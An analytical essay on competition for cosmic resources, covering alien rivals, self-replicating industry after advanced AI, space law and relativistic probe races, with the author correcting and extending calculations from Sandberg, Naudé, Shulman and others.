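Sandberg considers which galaxies a civilization should aim for if it expects alien competitors. Few galaxies are nearby, and rivals will probably have claimed the most distant ones before its probes arrive. He concludes that the civilization should concentrate on galaxies at distances of the order of $\lambda^{-1/3}$, where $\lambda$ describes how common civilizations are.

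He defines $\lambda$ as a rate per unit volume of spacetime, but $\lambda^{-1/3}$ is a length only if $\lambda$ is a number per unit volume of space. He also writes that the colonized volume grows as $ct^3$, which should be $(ct)^3$. Neither slip affects his main idea, which we can restate using the spatial density $n$.

Assume again that everyone starts together and moves at the same speed. We win a galaxy at distance $r$ if no rival arose within $r$ of it, and the chance of that is $e^{-4\pi n r^3/3}$. The number of galaxies at distance $r$ grows as $r^2$. The galaxies we can expect to win are therefore distributed as

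$$r^2 e^{-4\pi n r^3/3}$$

which peaks at $0.54\,n^{-1/3}$. With one civilization per cube a billion light years on a side, the peak is at 540 million light years. Only a tenth of the winnable galaxies are closer than 290 million light years, and only a tenth are beyond 820 million. The ones that a short delay would cost us tend to be further out, most often at about 680 million light years. Much nearer galaxies are probably ours even if we dawdle.

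Nobody knows $n$. Sandberg shows that if every order of magnitude is equally likely, the priority of each distance should fall as $1/r$, so the range from 10 to 100 million light years gets the same weight as the range from 100 million to a billion. He recommends spreading resources this way out to the edge of the reachable universe. This seems to give distant targets too little weight, because it reflects only how likely each spacing is. The further range contains a thousand times as many galaxies, so a civilization that wants as many as possible should favour it more heavily.

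Sandberg's threshold for rivals too rare to matter is $\lambda < (4\pi/3)/d_h^3$, where $\lambda$ is the density of civilizations and $d_h$ is the radius of the reachable universe, but the $4\pi/3$ should be in the denominator. A sphere of that radius contains one civilization on average when the density is $3/(4\pi d_h^3)$, about 17 times lower. Because both sides are expanding, civilizations can also meet when their origins are up to twice as far apart, which lowers the threshold by another factor of eight. The corrected threshold is one civilization per 150,000 cubes, each a billion light years on a side. Even at that density, if civilizations are scattered randomly, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one rival is close enough to meet. Being reasonably sure of never meeting one requires a density perhaps 20 times lower.

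### Should the possibility of alien AI speed up AI on Earth?

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) recommends developing AI faster as a precaution against alien civilizations. He expects any advanced alien civilization we meet to be an artificial intelligence, and thinks it would threaten our existence. He also recommends sustained economic growth and more research into why we see no aliens. His argument, which he presents as a thought experiment, combines the concern that aliens will attack us with the concern that they will take territory before we do.

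The fear of attack comes from the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. No civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and any civilization might suddenly leap ahead in technology, so each has a reason to hide and to destroy anyone it finds. Naudé illustrates this with a simple game in which Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal, and aliens who hear it can reply, stay silent or strike. If they strike, Earth loses one unit and they get a positive payoff for removing a future threat. Every other outcome gives both sides zero. The aliens' best response to a signal is therefore to strike, so Earth should not broadcast.

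The dark forest argument depends entirely on assuming that contact brings no benefit and that an attacker loses and risks nothing by striking, although Naudé says that an attacker would worry about revealing its position. Calculations of territory can't measure the danger from such an attacker, because survival is at stake. But the argument doesn't clearly support moving quickly. Naudé thinks that some alien civilizations may be hundreds of millions of years ahead of us, and getting AI ten years sooner would hardly narrow that gap. He also cites a warning that a civilization that seems to be expanding rapidly might provoke a pre-emptive strike. Someone who takes the argument seriously therefore has a reason to build defences quietly rather than race into space.

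Naudé's concern with territory is closer to the subject here. He argues that resources on any one planet are finite, that natural selection may favour civilizations that expand, and that one which stays at home risks losing resources to others and eventually being overcome. This part we can test. He cites an estimate that we should encounter an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. If that is when the two fronts would meet, a year's delay costs 1.5 parts in 500 million, or about one part in 330 million. (If it is when the alien front would reach an Earth that had stayed at home, the loss is twice as large.)

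If faster AI development let us start expanding ten years earlier, it would save about 3 parts in 100 million of our eventual territory. If the hurry also raised the chance of losing everything by more than 3 in 100 million, we would expect to end up with less. Naudé describes the chance that a badly designed AI causes human extinction as "non-trivial", and he notes that nobody has yet solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. So on his own figures, the concern about losing territory gives us almost no reason to speed up AI development.

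But Naudé's paper also cites an estimate of around 36 communicating civilizations in the Milky Way. If they were spread evenly over the Galaxy's disc, they would be roughly 15,000 light years apart. Territory in a flat disc grows as the square of the radius, so each year's delay would lose $2f/D$ of it, or up to one part in 7,500. That would be a real reason to hurry if these neighbours were about to expand. However, Naudé also cites a calculation that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in 500,000 years, so any probes they launched more than 500,000 years ago should already be here. Either these civilizations don't expand or they have all, by coincidence, waited until now.

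Naudé acknowledges that his reasoning may project human habits onto machines. An alien AI might prefer to cooperate or to avoid others, or it might learn everything it wants from a distance and have no use for other planetary systems. Even if it is as acquisitive as he fears, starting to expand ten years sooner would save 1 per cent of our territory only if our expansion front and the AI's were due to meet within about 1,500 years.

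## Why is a race between rivals from the same planet tighter?

Rivals on Earth could start expanding within months of each other, and they would want the same asteroids, planets and sunlight. The speed of light hardly matters at this scale, since light gets from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours. The pace of early expansion depends instead on how fast machines can build more machines. If their number grows exponentially, a short head start can turn into a very large lead.

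Suppose that two rivals begin with the same amount of self-replicating industry, that it doubles every $T$ years, and that one of them starts $d$ years before the other. While both keep growing at this rate, the leader has

$$2^{d/T}$$

times as much industry as its rival. What counts is the number of doublings that fit into the lead.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a 1-month lead | Ratio with a 6-month lead | Ratio with a 1-year lead |
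|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 25 years (roughly the world economy today) | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

If both rivals draw on a single pool of material and keep whatever they take, their shares when the pool runs out are permanent. If both double every year, the one that starts a year late gets a third of the pool instead of half. If they double every month, it gets one part in 4,097. Even the smaller of these losses is about a hundred million times what a civilization loses from a year's delay when its nearest rivals are aliens a billion light years away.

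Even when the delay $d$ is much shorter than the doubling time $T$, a rival that would otherwise have got half the pool loses about $0.35\,d/T$ of its share. That is about 0.1 per cent per day of delay with yearly doublings and 1 per cent with monthly ones. But a rival loses this only by being later than the other. If both waited a year, each would still get half, so two rivals that could trust each other to wait would give up almost nothing.

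### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Exponential growth alone doesn't make the leader's advantage permanent. If each country can build only on its own land, the leader stops growing when it runs out of room, and a rival with as much land catches up a year later. The advantage lasts only if the leader uses its extra industry to take resources that the rival would otherwise have used.

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how this could happen in a June 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work of the most capable people.) Once AI and robots do nearly all the work, he argues, a country's power depends less on its population and skills and more on natural resources. Most of these have no owner, since the oceans are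 largely international waters and no state has territory beyond Earth.

In his example, a state releases robots that double twelve times in a year, which multiplies them by 4,096. A rival a year behind might then find the leader's robots on the Moon and all the asteroids, and have far too little industry to remove them. The rival would eventually get equally good AI and robots, but by then no resources would be left unclaimed.

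The example leaves out the size of the Solar System. A 4,096-fold increase would make the leader much larger than its rival, but it may still be tiny compared with the Solar System. If the leader starts with 100 tonnes of machinery, a year of monthly doublings gives it about 410,000 tonnes. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 billion billion tonnes, and using all of it would take about 54 doublings, or four and a half years. After one year, the leader could have a small machine on each of the million or more asteroids over a kilometre wide, but it couldn't have done much with them. Whether it had already won would depend on whether others treated a small machine as a claim to the asteroid. If they didn't, the leader would have to keep its lead for another three and a half years.

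MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a land grab with the growth of Russia, a modest regional power in the mid-1500s that had expanded its territory fifty-fold by 1900, partly thanks to better military technology. Modern Russia still draws much of its power from that land, despite several political upheavals since. In space, the leader might not have to fight anyone, or even make other countries poorer than before. It would also have a physical advantage, because followers would have to lift equipment out of Earth's gravity while the leader built with material already in space. It might even try to block its rivals' launches.

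The rival's best chance to resist would therefore come early. Shulman thinks a country one or two years behind might eventually be unable to fight back, since the leader could build thousands of interceptors for each of the follower's missiles and send swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country which sees this coming has a reason to use force while it still can. So a lead that looks decisive in the table may provoke a war while it is still small.

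### How quickly could industry double?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth an industrial explosion. Today, a company that doubles its machines also needs more people to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI and robots could replace nearly all skilled workers, that limit would disappear. Robots could mine the materials, build the power stations and make the chips that control more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how fast people build factories and robots now.

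Part of the estimate is based on a hypothetical robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. Because it can work almost around the clock, the robot would do the work of about five people, worth $250,000 a year. It would cost perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it would earn enough to buy another robot in less than six months.

Shulman uses similar figures for chips and energy. An AI chip with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $30,000 at the time of the interview. A skilled professional paid $100 an hour earns that in 300 hours. The best solar panels in sunny places take about two thirds of a year to produce the energy that went into making them. If they improved roughly tenfold again, he thinks energy production could double in about a month.

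These are payback times for the best machines, and the economy as a whole may double more slowly. The robot's earnings assume today's wages, which would fall if billions of robots competed for the same work. The solar figure spreads the energy used to build the factory over many years of production, but an industry that doubles every month would have to build a new factory for each month's extra output. Shulman acknowledges this problem and expects better technology to make up for it. He may be right, but the monthly doubling in his example is then an extrapolation that relies on machines nobody has built.

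Living things show that faster replication is physically possible. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, though they eat food made by other organisms. Duckweed is a better comparison because it grows from sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals. It can double in under 48 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse use these examples to argue that we shouldn't assume today's growth rates are near the limit, though they don't claim that industry would grow as fast as these organisms.

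Shortages of some materials could slow growth. Getting a hundred times today's energy from solar power would take about 20 billion tons of copper at current rates of use, roughly three times the amount in all known and estimated deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that industry could extract copper from much poorer rock or find substitutes. They also expect growth to start fairly gradually, because people will have to help build the first capable robots. A lead of a few months would therefore be worth much less early on than later.

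Travel is a bigger problem for monthly doublings in space. The Japanese probe Hayabusa2 took three and a half years to reach its asteroid, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx took just over two. An industry that doubled every month could double more than 20 times during either trip. Better engines would shorten the trips, and a large asteroid has room for many doublings before an industry has to leave. But an industry that has to keep spreading between asteroids will probably double more slowly than one that stays put, which makes any given lead less valuable.

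### What can make up for a late start

A latecomer can also make up for a delay of $T \log_2 k$, where $T$ is the doubling time, by starting with $k$ times as much machinery as the leader did. If machinery doubles yearly, a country that starts a year late can catch up by launching twice as much as the leader did. If it doubles monthly, the country would need to launch 4,096 times as much, which is unrealistic unless the leader started with very little.

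Growing faster works better. Suppose again that the leader starts with 100 tonnes, doubles every month and has 54 doublings to go before the asteroids run out. A rival that starts a year later with the same amount catches up by then if it doubles every 24 days. Shortening the doubling time by 20 per cent is thus enough to cancel a lead that looked overwhelming after the first year. The formula $2^{d/T}$ doesn't show this because it uses the same $T$ for both sides.

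MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about who would have the shorter doubling time. Authoritarian governments may be able to reinvest more of what their countries produce and ignore environmental rules. Countries willing to cut corners on safety might also gain an advantage. So a country that starts behind could still win, and the winner may well be the least careful country.

### Growth that speeds up

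With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the leader's ratio stays constant. It would rise if growth itself accelerated, for example because a larger economy runs more AI researchers, who find ways to make it grow faster still. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy economy of size

$$E(t) = e^{t^n}$$

where $n = 1$ gives exponential growth and a larger $n$ gives something faster. If one country is $c$ units of time ahead of another on the same curve, it is larger by a factor of $e^{(t+c)^n - t^n}$. With $n = 1$ and $c = 1$, the ratio is always 2.7. With $n = 2$ it also begins at 2.7, but it reaches 20 after one unit of time and almost 150 after two.

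Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers whether accelerating growth could give the leading country more than 99 per cent of world output. He looks at the economics and leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published the article, he concludes that the leader in AI could reach that share, but only if it tried hard. Trade and the spread of technology help other countries grow along with the leader, so trying hard would presumably mean restricting both.

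In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter expects leaks and spying to become much rarer once AIs do the sensitive work, which would help a leader keep its technology to itself. Few people would know the secrets, and a human spy couldn't join a company made up of AIs. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo.

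A country with 5 per cent of the world's industry has to grow 19-fold to match what the rest have now, which takes just over four doublings. If the others stood still, it would catch up in just over four months if its industry doubled monthly, or just over four years if it doubled yearly. But the condition about embargoes would be hard to meet, because a small country that needs foreign chips, metals and machine tools would be easiest to stop while it was trying to pull ahead.

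### Earth, then the Sun, then the Galaxy

Rivals from one planet could compete at three scales. They might first compete for control of Earth, through the most capable AI or through self-replicating industry. If nobody wins there, they could compete for the Sun's energy, which one of them could capture with a Dyson swarm. If several powers end up sharing the Sun, they could compete for the rest of the Galaxy. Whoever dominated the Sun's energy could probably decide who launched anything to other stars, so competition within the Solar System may matter most.

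The race might be decided on Earth, before anyone builds much in space. Shulman estimates that capturing 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide about a million watts per person, which is several hundred times what people use now, or roughly nine doublings. Going much further would overheat the planet. If industry doubled every month, a country with a nine-month lead would be about 500 times larger than its rivals when it reached that limit, and might be able to stop them from leaving Earth. If industry doubled every year, the same lead would make it only 1.7 times larger, and its rivals could still compete.

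However, a country that reached the limit on Earth would have to act quickly to keep its lead. It could grow no further there, and its rivals would reach the same limit nine months later if they had access to as much land and ocean. According to Shulman, the rest of the Solar System has about 2 billion times as much solar energy as Earth, enough for another 31 doublings. If the country used its temporary lead to expand into space first, it would still be growing when its rivals reached Earth's limit, and could stay ahead of them.

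In plans for a Dyson swarm, most of the growth comes late. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg describe how machines could take Mercury apart over 31 years and turn it into solar collectors, whose power would speed up the mining. About 99 per cent of the material comes out in the last four years. They allow five years to turn mined material into working collectors, which may be slow for a highly automated industry. If equipment doubled every month, a million tonnes of it would grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years, provided it could get rid of the heat. In either case, a swarm at a thousandth of its final size would be about ten doublings from completion.

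A swarm made from asteroids could follow a similar curve. Suppose the leader's first collectors power the production of more, so that their total area is about 80 times larger after four years and 150 times larger after five. The area would double every seven or eight months on average over the first four years, then grow more slowly in the fifth. If the leader spent $500 million on its first collectors, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend about $40 billion to match it immediately. These figures come from an informal model and are meant to illustrate how expensive catching up could become, not to forecast it.

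The dates and odds that people attach to such plans are mostly personal judgement. Some suggest that construction might begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. One guess is that competition on Earth will determine about 70 per cent of the long-term outcome, competition for the Sun about 30 per cent, and competition for the Galaxy almost nothing. All of these estimates depend heavily on when AI can run factories without people, which no engineering study could settle.

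The leader might not keep the Sun to itself either. Collectors in close orbits cast shadows on those further out, so a rival that started late but had more heat-resistant collectors might place them closer in and take sunlight from the leader. Both sides would then have a reason to keep moving their collectors inwards until the materials could not withstand the heat.

### Would anyone fall a year behind?

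A rival that already had the technology seems to have little reason to wait a year to use it. If industry doubled every month, waiting a year would be like a country today forgoing economic growth for a few centuries. Anyone who understood this would start at once, so the relevant lead is the difference between the dates on which the two sides became able to start, which might be only weeks. At that growth rate, a three-week lead would give the leader about 1.6 times as much industry as its rival, which is enough to matter but not enough to shut the rival out.

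Shulman also expects countries to feel strong pressure not to hold back. If a government restricts construction, a smaller country such as the United Arab Emirates might allow it and increase its income a hundredfold. He would be happy for the world economy to double every year instead of every month, which would leave more time to manage the dangers, but he thinks this would take an agreement among the great powers. This pressure makes a year-long gap unlikely, but it would also make the race hard to avoid.

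Large leads seem plausible in two cases: when the leader has AI its rivals can't yet copy, and when it keeps its project secret. A company could say that it was only mining asteroids, and thin solar collectors are hard to see from Earth when they are edge-on or on the far side of the Sun. But the programme that develops the collectors would be much harder to hide than a few collectors. If it has to invent automated mining, refining and manufacturing in deep space, it will probably need more money and people than the Apollo programme, and other governments are likely to notice.

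### What the law allows

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from acquiring any part of space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty uses the phrase "the province of all mankind" and has no rule for dividing up what people extract. Shulman recalls it as making space the common heritage of all mankind, but that more specific phrase comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

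The United States has filled that gap in its own favour. Under the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, American citizens and companies can own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids or elsewhere in space, although Congress added that the country was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, similarly state that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation. Signatories can also announce safety zones around their operations and expect others to coordinate with them before entering. More than 50 countries have signed, but China and Russia have not.

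On this reading, a company can't own an asteroid but can own every tonne it removes from it. The distinction makes sense for a mine that takes a small part of the asteroid, but it means very little if self-replicating machines turn the entire asteroid into solar collectors, because the company then owns all the material. No international body allocates orbits around the Sun either. A state or company could therefore build much of a Dyson swarm and still argue that it had broken no rules.

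Governments couldn't avoid responsibility by leaving the work to companies, because the Outer Space Treaty requires each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. A state could leave the treaty, but only on a year's notice. If it complied, its rivals would have that long to respond, which is enough time for twelve doublings on the fastest schedule.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think clearer rules could help even though nobody can reliably enforce them. If exclusive grabs of resources plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Under present law, countries could spend months arguing over whether mining had become appropriation while the mining continued. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also gives the danger of a temporary technological lead becoming a lasting one as a reason to work on the rules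 for space.

### What companies have begun to build

Current space projects are far from self-replicating industry. Google's Project Suncatcher aims to run AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and Elon Musk has discussed building thousands of satellites for the same purpose. The start-ups Karman+ and AstroForge have set out to mine asteroids, and investors have put tens of millions of dollars into the field. So far, only scientific missions have brought material back from asteroids. Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams and OSIRIS-REx about 120 grams, and few people objected when Japan and the United States kept them.

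These projects could still give a company with working satellites, frequent launches and experience of mining in space a head start over one starting from nothing. Governments may also extend their rules for small operations to very large ones. But none of the projects involves machines that can copy themselves. If all satellites are built on Earth and launched on rockets, the number in orbit can grow only as fast as factories and launch sites allow.

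A self-sustaining industry would also have to refine metals in low gravity, make its own chips and motors, move power and data over planetary distances, and keep everything working under constant radiation. It could import a few light components such as chips, but the supply of imports would then limit its growth. Until someone builds a factory in space that can make most of its own heavy parts, a year's head start there will produce a lead much closer to 2 to 1 than to 4,096 to 1.

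## Does the first to launch win?

The group with the most industry in the Solar System may not be the first to send probes out of it, because a rival could launch while the leader is still building. The leader's probes could still overtake the rival's if they are fast enough and the trip is long enough.

Sandberg analyses a race between two groups that start from the same place, want the same destinations and can turn mass into energy perfectly. The simplest way to compare speeds close to that of light is the Lorentz factor,

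$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

which is 1 for an object at rest, 2 at 87 per cent of the speed of light and 10 at 99.5 per cent. A probe of mass $m$ needs kinetic energy of $(\gamma - 1)mc^2$. If a group with total mass $R$ builds $N$ probes and converts everything else into launch energy, it has $R - Nm = (\gamma - 1)Nm$, and therefore

$$\gamma = \frac{R}{Nm}$$

If two groups send the same probes to the same targets, the Lorentz factor each group's probes reach is proportional to its resources. If the poorer group's probes reach 2, those of a rival with four times the resources reach 8 and arrive 147 years earlier over a thousand light years. The richer group can win every destination by arriving first.

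The poorer group could instead send fewer, faster probes. For example, there might be 100 equally good targets, with the richer group having 4 units of launch energy and the poorer group 1. If the richer group uses 0.04 units on each target, the poorer group can use slightly more than that on each of 24 targets, ignore the other 76, and arrive first at all 24. Sandberg points out that a richer group that knew about this could concentrate its own energy in the same way and still win. It would need just over 1 unit to beat its rival to those 24 targets, and would have almost 3 left for the rest.

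The richer group therefore wins everything only if it can respond after its rival has launched. It could make sure of this by keeping slightly more energy in reserve than the poorer group owns and answering each launch with a faster one. The poorer group's best chance is to hide its launches and choose its targets unpredictably.

### When a later launch arrives first

A probe that covers a distance $L$ at speed $v_1$ arrives after $L/v_1$ years. One that leaves $d$ years later at a higher speed $v_2$ arrives after $d + L/v_2$. The later probe gets there first if

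$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

The launch delay that a faster ship can make up grows in proportion to the distance. Travelling at 60 rather than 50 per cent of the speed of light makes up for a delay of 3.3 years over ten light years, 333 years over a thousand, and 333,000 years over a million.

Sandberg takes the idea from Andrew Kennedy's "wait calculation". Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes an incentive trap in which people may keep putting off a voyage because they expect a later, faster ship to overtake them. He shows that if speeds grow steadily, one departure date gives the earliest arrival.

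If speed doubles every $h$ years and the trip would take $\tau_0$ years today, leaving in $t$ years gives a total time of

$$t + \tau_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

The total time spent waiting and travelling is smallest if the ship launches when the trip would take $h/\ln 2$ years, or about 1.44 doubling times. Waiting another year shortens the trip by more than a year before that point and by less than a year after it.

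Kennedy's example is a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes his assumption that speeds double every 100 years and gives a travel time of 12,000 years at the starting speed. According to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), the best plan is to wait about 635 years and then travel for 145, for a total of 780 years. Travellers who waited 690 years would complete the trip in 100 years but arrive ten years later.

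In a comment on Centauri Dreams, Kennedy applied this to competing groups and warned that a group leaving at the wrong time would finish last. Another commenter objected that waiting doesn't improve technology by itself, because people often have to build the slow version before they can build a faster one. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic, but a group has to spend the waiting time building and testing, or its later probes won't be any faster. Kennedy also accepted that if growth slows, leaving earlier may be better.

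Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found much faster growth in top speeds, which doubled about every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. If that trend continued, there would be no point in waiting once a trip would take less than about 22 years. Because speed can't keep doubling near the speed of light, he also modelled steady growth in energy. In that model, a group should leave for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, as soon as it can travel at 20 per cent of the speed of light. For a star 16.6 light years away, it should wait until it can reach 57 per cent, and for much more distant targets, until it can travel at nearly the speed of light.

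The 15-year trend is doubtful, because Voyager 1 got its last boost from a planet in 1980 and nothing has left the Solar System faster since. But speeds could still improve a great deal. Bailer-Jones (2026) calculates in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* that a craft would have to travel about 1,500 times faster than Voyager 1 to reach the nearest star in 50 years.

### How much time extra speed can save

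No probe can travel faster than light, which limits how much time a late starter can make up. If an early probe would arrive $d$ years after a light signal sent at its launch, nothing that leaves more than $d$ years after the probe can overtake it. At high speeds this lag is about $L/(2\gamma^2 c)$, so ten times the Lorentz factor gives a hundredth of the lag. The table assumes static space. (Expansion would make the lags somewhat longer.)

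| Lorentz factor | Share of light speed | Mass converted to energy per kg launched | Lag behind light over a billion light years | Distance within which nothing can overtake a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 1 kg | 155 million years | 6.5 light years |
| 10 | 99.5% | 9 kg | 5 million years | 200 light years |
| 100 | 99.995% | 99 kg | 50,000 years | 20,000 light years |
| 1,000 | 99.99995% | 999 kg | 500 years | 2 million light years |

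Longer preparation can therefore beat an earlier launch. Raising a probe's Lorentz factor from 10 to 100 takes 11 times as much energy per kilogram. A group whose energy supply doubled every year would have 11 times as much after about three and a half years. If it waited until then to launch, over a billion light years its probes would arrive almost 5 million years before those of a rival that had launched immediately at the lower speed. The gains eventually run out, because going faster than a Lorentz factor of 1,000 could save at most 500 years over that distance.

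Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light shortens a trip by less than 1 per cent, but over a billion light years that saves 9 million years, which can decide who arrives first. A commenter on *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post about competition between intergalactic probes, argues that the extra speed takes a lot of energy for very little benefit, but this underrates the benefit in a race.

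The table also shows where a secret early launch might work. Sandberg suggests that if both sides expect better technology, they may wait until neither can improve further, at which point the richer one wins. This gives the poorer one a reason to launch early and quietly. At half the speed of light, its probe would reach a star ten light years away ten years after light would, so a rival that waited more than ten years would be too late. For a galaxy a million light years away, the rival could wait almost a million years and still win. Secrecy can therefore help the poorer side win nearby stars, but it helps little with distant galaxies unless the rival never tries to reach them.

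### Gathering nearby resources first

A poorer group can also become richer before it makes its main attempt. Sandberg describes a race to a destination 200 light years away. One group has 80 per cent of the Solar System's resources, travels at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives in 240 years. The other has 20 per cent, can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would arrive in 361 years.

Suppose the poorer group settles the nearby stars first, and that each cubic light year contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of material. After $t$ years of expanding at speed $v_3$ it controls a sphere of radius $v_3 t$, so its resources grow as the cube of time:

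$$R(t) = \frac{4\pi}{3}\rho\,(v_3 t)^3, \qquad \gamma(t) = 1 + \frac{R(t)}{Nm}$$

Here $\rho$ is the amount of material per unit of volume. The group then uses everything it has gathered to launch its long-distance probes. By Sandberg's formula, the best case is to gather for about 12 years, and the probes then arrive 214 years after the start, 26 years before the richer group's. By the time it launches them, the group has reached everything within about seven light years, collected about five solar systems' worth of material, and can launch at almost 99 per cent of the speed of light.

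The group wins if it gathers energy for between about 7 and 40 years before launching. With less than 7 years, it has too little energy. After 40 years, the group would arrive too late at any speed, because even light would take another 200 years to get there.

The example leaves out the time needed to put the new material to use. Sandberg mentions that this delay could defeat the strategy and cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years. That would raise the poorer group's total from 214 years to 254, and it would lose. To win, it would have to turn the material into launch energy within about 26 years. Over 2 million light years, though, the richer group's probes would arrive about 400,000 years after light, so 40 years of construction would hardly matter.

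The poorer group wins only because its rival ignores the nearby stars, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. The richer group could have sent faster probes to the same stars, taken their resources and then launched for the distant target. If both sides understand this, they will race for the nearest few stars before distant galaxies, and a head start of a few years can be decisive in that first race.

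Neither side would have to gather energy for very long. The energy available grows with the cube of the distance settled, so the radius needed grows only with the cube root of $\gamma - 1$. Raising the Lorentz factor $\gamma$ from 2 to 100 takes a region only 4.6 times as wide. At some point, energy no longer limits the probes.

### What limits the speed

Braking is probably the hardest problem, and it already accounts for most of a probe's launch mass. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram replicator from 99 per cent of the speed of light would take a fusion-powered probe of 1.3 billion tonnes, or a fission-powered one heavier than Jupiter. Even with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into light, the probe would have to weigh 20 times as much as the part that lands if it travelled at a Lorentz factor of 10, and 200 times as much at 100. Launching at a Lorentz factor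 of 100 instead of 10 would take 11 times as much energy if the launch mass stayed the same, but about 110 times as much with the extra fuel included.

Bailer-Jones points out that laser-driven sails avoid the fuel problem at launch but cannot stop at the target. Magnetic sails could slow a craft by dragging against charged gas, but they would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh several tonnes even if made from light materials that don't exist yet.

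Dust matters less on short trips. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) cites an estimate that it would wear away only about half a millimetre of a craft travelling to the nearest star at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. The danger on longer trips is a rare large grain. Sandberg assumes that a probe can't survive an impact with more energy than it would take to break all its chemical bonds, which gives a limit of

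$$\gamma_{\text{lim}} = 1 + \frac{k\,m}{m_{\text{dust}}c^2}$$

where $k$ is about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. If a probe weighing 1 kg has to survive a grain of 2.5 micrograms, its top speed is 63 per cent of the speed of light. A 100 kg probe could reach a Lorentz factor of about 30. A group with more resources can therefore buy some extra speed by building heavier probes, though this makes them harder to stop.

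It could also send more probes and accept that most will be lost. At higher speeds, smaller and more common dust grains can destroy a probe, so the number needed rises steeply. Extending Armstrong and Sandberg's dust calculation from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light raises the number from about 31 unshielded probes per galaxy to about 17,000. With their antimatter rockets, launching that many to each of 4.1 billion galaxies would take a Dyson swarm just under two years, which is worth it to arrive millions of years sooner.

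Much higher speeds are not worth the preparation time. On the same assumptions, reaching a Lorentz factor of 40 would take about 5,000 years of the swarm's output, and reaching 50 would take about 270,000. Going from 40 to 50 would save only about 110,000 years of travel over a billion light years, which is less than the extra preparation time. Good shielding could considerably raise the speed worth preparing for.

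Gas heats the probe, because at these speeds it hits like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that at a Lorentz factor of 2, interstellar gas delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12. A thin rod of the same length could go up to 96 before getting that hot, because it has much less area facing forwards.

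These heating limits apply inside galaxies. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) puts the safe limit there at a Lorentz factor of 1.3, or 64 per cent of the speed of light, because above that speed collisions with gas start to create new particles. Between galaxies there is far less to hit, and the radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes a serious obstacle only at a Lorentz factor of around 100 million. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore suggest that probes might first travel to staging points outside the Milky Way and launch for other galaxies from there.

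### When both sides reach the limit

Once both groups can launch at the same top speed, extra energy no longer gets a probe to its destination sooner, so a group that launches a year late can't make up the time. Sandberg notes that this makes launching first more tempting.

But over a billion light years, the speeds would have to match to within about one part in a billion for this to hold. Two groups with different engines and shields would rarely have speeds that close, even if the same physical limit applied to both. For distant galaxies, small engineering differences would probably matter more than who launched first. The launch date matters most for nearby stars, where a slightly faster ship has too little time to overtake one that left earlier.

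If neither side can predict those small differences, the race becomes partly a lottery, because any probe might win by being slightly faster or because the rival's probe hits something. Sandberg gives the chance of winning as the ratio of the two groups' resources, but that ratio is the odds, not the probability. If every probe is equally likely to arrive first, a group with a quarter of its rival's resources wins one target in five. Below the speed limit, with full information, it would win none. The poorer group might also choose faster or more lightly shielded probes that will probably fail, since it gains nothing from a safe probe that arrives second. The richer group can use reliable probes to secure the targets it values most.

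A latecomer can also win most of a galaxy without being faster. *Relativistic Colonization* compares a single probe, which has to land and build others before it can spread, with a later wave that reaches every part of the galaxy at once. Suppose the galaxy is a disc 100,000 light years across and the wave arrives 10,000 years after the first probe. Even if the probe landed in the centre and spread at almost the speed of light, it would have reached only about 4 per cent of the disc by then.

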